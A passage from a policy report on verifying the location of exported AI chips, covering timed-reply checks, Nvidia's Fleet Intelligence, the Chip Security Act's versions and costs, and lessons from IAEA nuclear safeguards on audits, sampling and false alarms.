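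The assumptions the scenarios share matter more than the number of scenarios. Modelers have to assume how much smuggling takes place and how many smugglers would learn to defeat a timed check. The amount of smuggling is very uncertain, as the estimates described earlier show, and nobody knows how many smugglers would learn to defeat the check.

A per-dollar comparison also doesn't show that the cheaper method finds the most important cases. Timed replies might catch many careless resellers but miss a government laboratory that could extract keys. The CSET researchers recommend keeping physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. Avellar similarly suggests using timed replies first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

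CSET also acknowledges serious limitations in timed replies. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing a Tech Times article, reports CSET's estimate that they are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. With that margin of error, the method can't reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

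Feldgoise says that location checks would give BIS leads and make smuggling more expensive. The extra cost might deter some smugglers, but he says it is impossible to know how many.

### What Nvidia's software can do

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country its chips were in. According to a Reuters report in The Star, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), Nvidia had demonstrated the software privately and planned to offer it to customers as an option. The Decoder, also drawing on Reuters, reported that the software measured communication delays and did not use GPS.

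NVIDIA presented the same software as an optional service for monitoring power use, temperature and faults. It also said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

The service, called Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available. Customers install a small program on their servers that collects data but can't change the servers' settings. NVIDIA says the service checks signed evidence from each supported GPU every day, or on request, to confirm that the chip is genuine and its configuration is approved. These checks work only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper chips such as the H100 but can't verify their signed evidence. The Intel service described earlier can verify it for the H100.

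Nvidia's account of the finished service does not mention timed replies. *Grouping and Tagging*, a page of its manual, describes a much simpler way to record location. The customer assigns each server to a "compute zone", usually a region or data centre, and can edit the zone's GPS coordinates. A customer could therefore list a server in Shenzhen under a zone in Singapore. That is acceptable in a tool for organising one's own equipment, but an export control officer would need other evidence of where the server is.

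On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia described the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It said the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia staff would continue to check products at customers' sites after shipment.

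Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to operators who refused. Requiring the software is a significant change from offering it as an option, because smugglers had no reason to install it voluntarily. But someone who stole a server could remove the software or disconnect the server, and the missing reports would then be the only warning.

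### Evidence that timing works in practice

Supporters and opponents disagree about how ready the method is. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, calls ping-based verification "proven technology". The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

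However, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for confirmation.

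Tests on ordinary networks support the basic idea. IAPS used real internet delays from WonderNetwork to illustrate how regulators might check chips in Japan and China. *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites 2022 research by Kohls and colleagues with a median error below 100 km, and adds that accuracy depends on how close together the landmark servers are.

A median error of 100 km would be small enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but half the results would be further off than that. These tests also did not involve smugglers trying to hide AI chips. A stronger trial would put working chips in several countries, ask an independent team to make them appear to be elsewhere, and count how often the check failed chips that were where their owners said.

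Existing chips may not need new hardware, but AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that they would need a firmware update. It also argues that the location check could give useful early warning even if it were not fully secure.

### Location does not show who is using a chip

Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries instead of smuggling them, and those chips would pass every location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American cloud company or an intermediary with links to China.

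This limitation is serious because remote rental may be easier than smuggling. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) calls remote cloud access the "path of least resistance" around the chip controls. Better location checks could even encourage remote rental by making smuggling more expensive.

The United States has since restricted some of these rentals. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Overseas data centres now need a licence if they supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

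An H100 scores about 15,800 points on the measure BIS uses for its chip controls, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second (1,979) multiplied by the 8 bits in each number. The limit would therefore be roughly 760 H100s. A timed reply could help confirm that those chips were overseas, but a regulator would need other information to find out whether the customer was Chinese.

Avellar separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who has access to it and what they use it for. Customer records can help show who has access. According to Faisal, The Information reported that before Nvidia allocates any chips to neoclouds, it now asks them to list their customers and how much computing each one needs. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement.

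Even with a list, a shell company can still hide the real user. Avellar recommends that before a sale, exporters search company filings and other public records for links to restricted firms, but notes that these searches can't provide continuous monitoring afterwards.

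## What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is a proposed US law meant to stop advanced AI chips from reaching countries barred from receiving them after export. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill but had not released the final text. The first version, from May 2025, would have required location verification. Later versions also accept audits and statements from trusted companies, so some exporters might comply without any new technology on the chip.

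### The original bill

Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. The House text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before it was exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country.

The bill left the method of location verification open, requiring only that it be feasible and appropriate on the day the bill became law. This would have ruled out any method still in development.

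Companies with export licences would also have had to report promptly to BIS if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or had gone to a different user, or that somebody had tampered with it or tried to.

The act would give Commerce a year to study more ambitious techniques. The study would have to examine ways to prevent tampering, verify a chip's workload (what it computes), and change how an illicitly acquired chip works. It would also have to estimate what defeating each method at scale would cost a smuggler. If Commerce found any of these methods appropriate, it would have to make them compulsory within another two years.

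Senator Tom Cotton introduced a nearly identical bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025. The main difference is that Commerce would coordinate its studies with the Secretary of Defense.

### A choice of methods

By July 2025 a House draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), had extended the first deadline to one year and added a list of acceptable methods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version with such a list by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered a longer text for the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It lists:

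- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the customer is supposed to keep the chips;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable;
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

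Commerce could require different methods for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a statement from an American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Ireland, but require both audits and timed replies from a reseller in Malaysia.

The "attestations" in the amendment are statements by companies, not the signed messages from chips described earlier. An American company would have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The July 2025 draft mentioned only control and operation. Adding repair and disposal would make it harder for someone to report a working chip as broken and then sell it. The amendment doesn't clearly apply the same condition to the other firms that Commerce considers reliable, so Commerce would have to settle that in its regulations.

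In nuclear safeguards, inspectors check the operator's declaration, but under the June amendment a company's declaration could count as verification. The declaration may be good evidence if the company's own staff run the data centre. But a dishonest manager could keep reporting missing chips as present until someone else counted them.

The audits might also be too predictable. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't say they must be random or at short notice. If a data centre knew the date, it could move incriminating equipment beforehand or borrow chips to replace missing ones. Rehman has no legal training and describes the analysis as not deeply researched, but the point is sound. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason. Commerce could still require surprise audits in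 its regulations, because the word "periodic" doesn't rule them out.

### A narrower question

The 2025 bill required location verification in general. The June amendment requires checking only whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. This is easier to check because a timed reply can often rule out China without showing exactly where a chip is.

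However, a check designed only to rule out China could miss an early stage of smuggling. A chip licensed for Singapore could pass the check while in Malaysia, which smugglers have used as a route to China.

Both versions also apply the requirement when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. They don't clearly cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are. The law would therefore largely not apply to the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably taken into China, whatever method Commerce chose.

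### When the rules would take effect

The table shows the latest date for each step if the president signed the law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable methods | No such step | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | No such step | 27 September 2027 |
| First methods compulsory | 29 June 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| First study of further methods finished | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2028 |
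| Further methods compulsory | 31 December 2029, if Commerce finds them appropriate | 31 December 2030, if Commerce chooses to require them |

The June timetable leaves 95 days between the proposed regulations and the final ones. In that time Commerce would have to collect public comments, respond to them and settle how each method should work. Exporters would also need time to prepare, but would not know the exact requirements until the final rule came out.

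Rehman objects to the long deadlines, some of which fall after the date by which Rehman expects AI to have transformed the world. But the deadlines are maximums, and Rehman suggests pressing Commerce to act sooner. A year doesn't seem excessive for a new system of audits and timed replies across many countries. The four years allowed for stronger methods are harder to defend, because some of those methods could be ready earlier. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a simple tamper-evident enclosure could be in use within one to three years.

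### Limits on what Commerce must require

The June amendment states that it does not direct Commerce to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The July 2025 draft had very similar limits.

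The wording does not direct the Commerce Department to require these measures, but it does not prohibit the department from doing so. It also leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. A later administration might try to use those powers to require a kill switch, but it couldn't cite this law as a mandate.

The requirements for security mechanisms would not apply to factories that only make chips designed by other companies, although the Commerce Department could still demand information from them. Most of the work would therefore fall to designers such as Nvidia and to exporters. The rules would also not apply to chips in the United States, chips for uses outside data centres, or ordinary central processors.

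Commerce could also waive the requirements entirely if it found that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis. The reasoning is that if customers could easily buy equally good chips with no checks, the rules would cost American companies sales without keeping computing power from China.

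The July 2025 draft already included a waiver, which required only seven days' notice. It also required Commerce to first use a "foreign direct product rule", which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

The March version, as Rehman quotes it, required a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment instead requires one to the extent consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's own report. If the report recommended only company statements for most exporters, Commerce could adopt that weak rule without justifying a waiver to Congress.

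### Which techniques remain

The next table shows what happened to each technique between the first bill and the June amendment.

| Technique | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Central record of chips, places and users | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one, with information from more companies |
| Physical audits | Not named | One of the accepted methods |
| Company statements | Not named | One of the accepted methods |
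| Timed replies | Not named, but location verification compulsory | One of the accepted methods |
| Tamper prevention, including secure enclosures | Study first, then compulsory if appropriate | Later study, then optional for Commerce |
| Usage attestation | Study of workload verification | Not named |
| Changing how illicit chips work | Study | Not named |

The central record may be the most useful part, because US authorities still lack anything like the IAEA's material accounts. Both versions would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of each covered chip. The 2025 bill would let the department demand information for this record only from licence holders. The June amendment would extend that power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing, exporting or physically guarding exported chips.

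Commerce could then compare independent accounts of the same sale. If Nvidia reported selling 10,000 chips to a server manufacturer, and the manufacturer's customers together reported receiving 9,200, an investigator would have 800 chips to look for. The IAEA makes a similar comparison when one plant ships nuclear material to another. But the amendment says Commerce "may" keep the record, so a department short of staff could decide not to.

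The Chip Security Act would leave secure enclosures to the later study, which still covers ways to prevent tampering. Commerce would no longer have to examine usage attestation, but could still do so as another method of preventing unauthorised use. The AI Overwatch Act, another proposal for the same defence bill, would address part of the problem by targeting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips overseas, but it would not reveal what permitted customers do with the chips they rent.

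### Progress through Congress

The House passed its defence bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). It is unclear whether the bill included Huizenga's amendment. Members submit proposed amendments to the House Rules Committee, which decides which can go to a vote, so offering an amendment does not mean that the House adopted it.

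*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chip Security Act was one of three export-control bills due to go into the Senate's defence bill. The others were the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. The Senate bill was still the Armed Services Committee's version in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the House bill.

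Tim Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for Cotton's bill. On 3 December he signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. Negotiators expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances now look good.

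The final wording could still differ from the June amendment. Faisal describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that Commerce could still choose the method. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the package, described a stricter requirement, that any chip leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Under the June text, Commerce could accept an audit or a company's statement instead of a tag.

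### The case for the bill

Supporters argue mainly that American chips are helping China's armed forces and that existing controls let chips through. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says the United States should not export advanced chips unless it is confident that the Chinese military won't get them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, adds that location verification is part of the Trump administration's AI plan.

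Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. His admission supports the case for acting against smuggling, but it doesn't show which method would work.

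Some of the senators' concerns go beyond what location checks can detect. Scott listed intermediaries in other countries and remote access alongside smuggling in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A record of users could help identify intermediaries, but a location check would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip in Singapore, because the chip stays there.

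The bill could also benefit exporters. Its supporters expect better checks to let the United States approve larger shipments to more countries, and Commerce would have to report on whether it could relax controls for chips that have the mechanisms. For Nvidia, easier exports to a country like Malaysia, where the government may want data centres but Washington worries about smuggling, could be worth more than the checks would cost.

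### Objections from industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", a description that fits the first bill better than the later versions. The first bill's 180-day deadline for location checks on every exported chip would have been demanding. The later versions are more feasible to the extent that they rely on counting equipment, which auditors already know how to do. The objection still applies to checking the location of many chips by timing their replies, because nobody has published a large trial in which smugglers tried to cheat.

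Newsroom America relayed Representative Bill Foster's account of a conversation with Nvidia, which suggests the company may be less doubtful in private. Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing, so his account alone is not strong evidence. But *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since said its new Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign cloud companies will help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". Nvidia would now find it hard to argue that all technical monitoring is infeasible, even though customers can enter their own locations in the software.

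Other opponents object to using the defence bill for this purpose. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) wants Congress to pass the bill, formally the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), in a form that does not harm the AI chip industry. Similar lobbying has worked before. According to Faisal, Nvidia lobbied in 2025, with White House backing, to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

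Another objection is that new firmware can contain flaws, and if every exported chip ran the same firmware, a hacker could use one flaw against all of them. The danger would be greatest with a kill switch, because the hacker might be able to shut down whole data centres. A timed reply only requires the chip to sign a random number, so it should carry much less risk, provided the signing key and firmware updates are well protected.

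Commerce would have to study whether stronger methods could introduce new vulnerabilities, and the June amendment does not direct it to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The word "meaningfully", which was not in the July 2025 draft, gives Commerce more room to accept a small risk. It probably needs that room, because almost any new software adds some risk.

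Companies developing location verification technology, such as Lucid Computing, could gain many customers if Commerce required their kind of product. This commercial interest is a reason to test their claims independently before relying on them, just as Nvidia's interest in selling chips is a reason to test its claims that checks are too difficult. Because of the list of methods, technology firms would also have to compete with auditors.

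### What it would cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version the Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to finish the regulations, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and write reports.

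That list of tasks does not include inspections. Even if all ten employees spent 230 days a year inspecting data centres, they would provide 2,300 days, about a sixth of the 14,302 days that IAEA staff spent in the field in 2023. Any large audit programme would therefore need exporters or their customers to pay for it, or Congress to give BIS more money. At the $10,000 per inspection assumed earlier, visiting 1,000 data centres once a year would cost $10 million, about four times the annual cost of the ten employees.

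The estimate also doesn't include what licensed exporters would spend on timed replies, audits or new firmware. The Congressional Budget Office doesn't count new licence conditions as a mandate on business, because companies already need a licence to export these chips, with no presumption of approval. It does count the duty of unlicensed companies to supply information, but expects that to cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold in US law for a significant mandate. The $12 million is therefore a fair guide to the cost for BIS, but not to the cost of the whole system.

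### A condition of export

The law would work abroad through export licences. Because the United States can refuse to license a chip export, it can also make an audit or a timed reply a condition of the licence. The receiving country's government does not have to sign an agreement.

IAEA safeguards are instead based on an agreement that the inspected state has signed, so an inspector who asks to see a storage room can cite that agreement.

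An American auditor in Malaysia would have no such promise to rely on. She could enter a data centre if the owner had agreed to audits when buying the chips, or if the Malaysian authorities allowed it. If the owner refused, she couldn't insist on going in, though BIS could withhold future licences and penalise anyone who had broken US law.

Local law could also be an obstacle, since some countries restrict what data companies may send abroad. The June amendment requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work in those countries and to be flexible where necessary. For example, if a country forbade its data centres from sending usage or customer records to Washington, Commerce might have to rely on audits by a local firm.

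An export condition has the advantage of speed, because Commerce could have rules in place a year after the law passed without negotiating with every country that buys chips. But the rules would bind foreign companies only as long as they wanted American chips or feared American penalties. Congress could also repeal the law, and Commerce could waive it, without asking the countries where the chips are.

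## What follows a broken seal or a missing reply

A broken seal or a missing reply has to be investigated because it does not show what happened. A technician may have knocked the seal with a ladder, or somebody may have taken the plutonium behind it. A chip that stops replying may have lost its network connection, burned out or been taken out of the country. IAEA inspectors can usually find out whether material was taken by measuring it again, but US officials would first have to find the chip.

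### From a broken seal to the Board of Governors

The IAEA uses "anomaly" to mean an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or a problem that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion about a state. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists evidence of tampering with the agency's equipment as a possible anomaly, but adds that an anomaly at a seal or camera doesn't necessarily mean that material is missing.

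A case that began with a broken seal or a dark camera would go roughly as follows:

1. Somebody discovers the failure. If plant staff break a seal by accident or in an emergency, the IAEA expects to hear by the fastest means available. Otherwise an inspector may find the damage on her next visit, or a nightly health message may show that a camera has stopped working.
2. Inspectors work out where they have lost continuity of knowledge. A broken seal on one drum puts only that drum in doubt. If the only camera in a storeroom fails, the doubt extends to everything in the room that has no intact seal of its own.
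3. They measure the material in doubt and compare the results with the earlier ones. If the figures agree, they fit a new seal or repair the camera, and continuity of knowledge starts again from that day.
4. If the figures disagree, or inspectors can't reach the material, the IAEA asks the operator and the state to explain. It also sends the state a formal statement, usually within 60 days of each inspection, that lists any discrepancies and whether the two sides have resolved them.
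5. If the explanation is inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, which may cover places and information that routine inspections don't. It has to consult the state first and needs the state's agreement to the extra access.
6. The agency's Director General can take the case to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The Board can call on the state to act and can report it to the UN Security Council, as it has done with North Korea and Iran.

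Most cases presumably end at the third step, since seals and cameras also fail by accident. But if someone cut a seal, a matching measurement doesn't explain why. They might have been testing how quickly the IAEA would notice, so inspectors would still want an explanation from the operator.

Even a resolved case leaves some doubt, because every measurement has a margin of error. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) says the agency aims for "credible assurance" because absolute assurance is impossible.

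### Material that is hard to measure again

Some material is very difficult to remeasure. Bernd Richter's *Containment and Surveillance – Status and Perspectives* points out that operators store nuclear material long-term in thick-walled casks that they do not intend to open for regular stocktaking. Spent fuel is also intensely radioactive, so opening a cask requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

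For material like this, the IAEA normally uses two containment and surveillance measures together. If a camera fails but the seal on the cask is intact, inspectors may still be confident enough in the contents to leave the cask closed.

A second device helps much less if the same fault can disable both devices. Suppose each device has a 1% chance of failing between inspections. If the failures are independent, both will fail about once in 10,000 inspection periods. But if both run on a power supply that fails once in 200 periods, they will fail together at least 50 times as often. The same applies to deliberate attacks, because a trick that fools one camera will probably fool another of the same model but probably won't fool a seal.

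The IAEA also tries to avoid having to reopen containers. Before an operator welds a canister of spent fuel shut, an automated system can check that the operator's declarations match the data from the IAEA's equipment. At a storage site, inspectors can seal a cask to an immovable object so that they don't have to lift the cask later to examine its base.

Two landmark servers that time replies from the same chip would not be independent in this sense, because a smuggler who copied the chip's private key could fool both. A timed reply combined with a seal on the server that holds the chip would be harder to defeat, because the smuggler would also have to get past the seal.

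### How many items to check

When a failure affects many items, inspectors can measure a random sample. The IAEA calculates the size of the sample with this formula, rounding up to a whole number:

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items, d is the number of missing items, and b is the accepted chance of failing to detect the diversion. If inspectors check n of the N items, they have a chance of about 1 − n/N of overlooking any particular missing item, and so a chance of about (1 − n/N)^d of overlooking all d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

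Suppose a camera fails in a store of 200 unsealed drums, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. A thief who wanted a significant quantity, 8 kg, would have to empty at least four drums. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one emptied drum (b = 0.1), inspectors need to measure 88 drums.

The next table applies the formula to 100,000 chips. The three detection levels are ones that the IAEA commonly uses.

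| Chips missing | Checks for a 20% chance of detection | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 70 | 230 |
| 100 | 223 | 691 | 2,277 |
| 10 | 2,207 | 6,697 | 20,568 |

Finding evidence of 1,000 missing chips is quite easy. At five minutes per check, an auditor could do the 230 checks needed in about 19 hours. Finding evidence of ten missing chips would take her more than 200 working days, but ten chips have so little strategic value that a regulator could reasonably accept the risk.

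These figures are for chips that are all in one place. If the chips were spread evenly over 1,000 data centres, 230 randomly chosen chips would be at about 205 sites, and travel would take far longer than the checks. The auditor also needs a complete list of chips to choose from.

The formula also assumes that an inspector always detects a loss when she checks the affected item. This is often untrue of nuclear material, because a thief may take only part of a drum's contents. Inspectors therefore divide the sample between quick measurements and more precise ones. An auditor looking for a whole chip has an easier job, if she asks for it by serial number and checks its key.

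### Periodic and surprise audits

A random sample is less useful if the operator has time to prepare. Under a standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. It can also make some routine inspections without notice.

With a day's warning, a dishonest operator might borrow fuel from another plant to replace what he has taken. The IAEA can counter this by inspecting both plants at the same time. At fuel fabrication plants, it can instead use short-notice random inspections. The operator regularly sends details of his work to a secure electronic mailbox before he knows whether inspectors are coming. When the inspectors arrive, they check the plant against a declaration he can no longer change.

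A data centre could send a similar list each day of its chips and the servers they were in. An auditor would arrive on a random day and pick chips from the latest list. By checking their keys, she would detect a chip borrowed to replace a missing one, because it couldn't sign as the missing chip, but she could easily overlook the substitution if she only counted servers.

Surprise audits are especially important when chips are away only temporarily. Suppose an owner lends chips to a forbidden user for 30 days a year. If he knows the date of an annual audit, he can get the chips back in time. An audit on a random day would have about an 8% chance of falling within the 30 days, and 12 such audits a year would have about a 64% chance of catching him. The value of the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits would therefore depend largely on whether Commerce chose fixed or random dates.

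### From a missing reply to a BIS visit

A company would probably be the first to learn of a missing or late reply from a chip. The Center for AI Safety says the Chip Security Act would send location data to companies and not directly to the government. The exporter would have to decide when a missing or late reply was serious enough to report, and might be reluctant to report a good customer. The IAEA collects data from its own equipment and makes this decision itself.

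Once BIS learned of the case, it could carry out an end-use check. These include checks before BIS grants a licence and verifications after shipment (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2026). A missing chip would call for the second kind, in which someone visits the customer and asks to see the chip.

BIS has few people to send. According to a bill in the U.S. Congress, it had 11 export control officers in foreign regions in 2025, and dozens of countries had no officer assigned to them. Export control officers completed more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the bill. If 11 officers did all of them, each would average about 127 a year, or more than two a week. The checks cover every kind of controlled export, and BIS processed over 45,000 licence applications in 2024.

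Staff from the International Trade Administration do some of BIS's end-use checks. In a report on firearms exports, the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS couldn't be sure these staff were qualified and impartial. The International Trade Administration's main job is to promote American exports, so its staff may have a conflict of interest when they inspect an American company's customer.

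More money may help. Avellar reports that the Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but expects the bureau would still be short of resources with that amount. BIS also has to plan how to use the money. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that the bureau had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, despite a growing workload. Officials told the GAO that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

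Avellar suggests that BIS could accredit independent auditors to do some of the work. No such system exists yet. If data centres chose and paid their own auditors, BIS would have to recheck some of the results, because an auditor who reported too many missing chips might lose customers.

The host government could also delay a BIS officer's visit. Delay matters more for chips than for most nuclear material. A state usually needs weeks or months to turn diverted material into a weapon, which gives inspectors some time to alert others, but a smuggled chip can be used as soon as someone installs it.

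There may also be nobody to question by the time an officer arrives. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that shell companies outside China often import chips legally, relabel them, send them to China and then disappear.

If a check fails or is inconclusive, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put the customer on a watch list, deny it export privileges, refuse its next licence or start enforcement action that may lead to criminal prosecution. Since November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting rules. BIS can therefore stop further sales to many suspicious customers in those countries without proving a crime.

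Under the same rule, Commerce will consider penalties, such as import restrictions or tighter chip controls, for countries that tolerate evasion. This gives a host government some reason to allow visits. But the US government would both investigate and judge the case, whereas the IAEA takes a dispute to a board of many states.

### When most alarms are false

A check that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if few chips have been diverted. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1% of a million chips, and a location check flags 90% of those but also 2% of the rest because of slow networks, power cuts and similar problems. The check would flag 9,000 diverted chips and 19,800 others.

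| | Number of chips | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Honest | 990,000 | 19,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 28,800 |

Only 9,000 of the 28,800 flags, about 31%, are for chips that were diverted. If smugglers had diverted 0.1% of the chips instead, the share would fall to about 4%. An official who treated every flag as proof of smuggling would therefore accuse many more honest owners than smugglers.

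The IAEA faces the same problem when it tests material accounts for losses. It generally accepts a false-alarm rate of around 1%, because inspectors have to investigate every alarm. In the chip example, halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would mean that about 48% of flags were real. But to do this the verifier might have to allow slower replies, and some diverted chips would then pass.

A second check would help more if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would flag 8,100 of the diverted chips again but only 396 of the honest ones, so about 95% of the remaining flags would be real. Repeating the timed check wouldn't provide that independence, because honest chips on slow routes would fail again. Asking the owner for a live video of the chip would be more independent, although the owner could try to fake it.

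Flags also tend to come in groups, since one network fault can affect a whole building. If each affected site had 20 flagged chips on average, the 28,800 flags would come from 1,440 sites. Visiting them all would take about as many checks as BIS reported for all kinds of exports in fiscal year 2024. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether technical controls can substitute for enforcement by institutions. In this example they can't, because the location check creates about a year's worth of site visits for enforcement staff.

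### Outages, scrapped chips and smuggled chips

A chip will fail to reply if it has lost its connection, burned out or been unplugged by a smuggler. The verifier can't tell which of these happened from a single missed reply, but the pattern over the following days may help.

In an outage, many chips at a site usually stop replying together and start again when the fault is repaired. The network provider's records should show the same interruption. A smuggler could stage an outage by switching off the power, but any chips he moved would not have their usual reply times when they came back online. If he returned them before restoring the power, their replies would look normal and would not show where they had been.

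A scrapped chip stops replying permanently, and a smuggled one may too, but the owner of a scrapped chip should still have it. The owner could show it to an auditor or return it to the manufacturer, which might be able to confirm that it was the right chip. IAPS suggests combining timed replies with a central chip registry. Such a registry could also record repairs and disposals.

Failure rates provide another clue. In the earlier example of a data centre with 100,000 chips, technicians opened 625 servers a year for repairs. If each repair meant scrapping one chip, chance alone would make the yearly total vary by about 25 in either direction. An owner who sold 100 working chips and reported them as broken would push the total to around 725, which should attract attention. If he sold only 20, the total would look normal. The comparison also requires a reliable expected failure rate, which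 could differ between data centres depending on heat, age and how heavily the chips are used.

### What an owner could offer in place of remeasurement

The closest equivalent to remeasuring plutonium is to show the chip to an auditor, who could check its identity key over a direct connection to the server. In one respect this is better than weighing a drum, which could contain different plutonium of the same weight. A valid signature identifies a particular chip, as long as nobody has copied its key.

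If the chip no longer works, the owner could hand it over. If he has sold it, he could name the buyer so that the auditor can check the chip there. An owner who can do none of these has lost track of the chip, whatever the reason, and BIS could take that into account when he next applies for a licence.

But when an owner presents a chip after a gap in monitoring, this shows only that the chip is there now. If all the plutonium in a store is still present after a camera failure, nobody has diverted it, whereas a chip can be used to train a forbidden model for a month and still be intact afterward. The owner would therefore have to account for the computing the chip did during the gap as well as for the chip itself.

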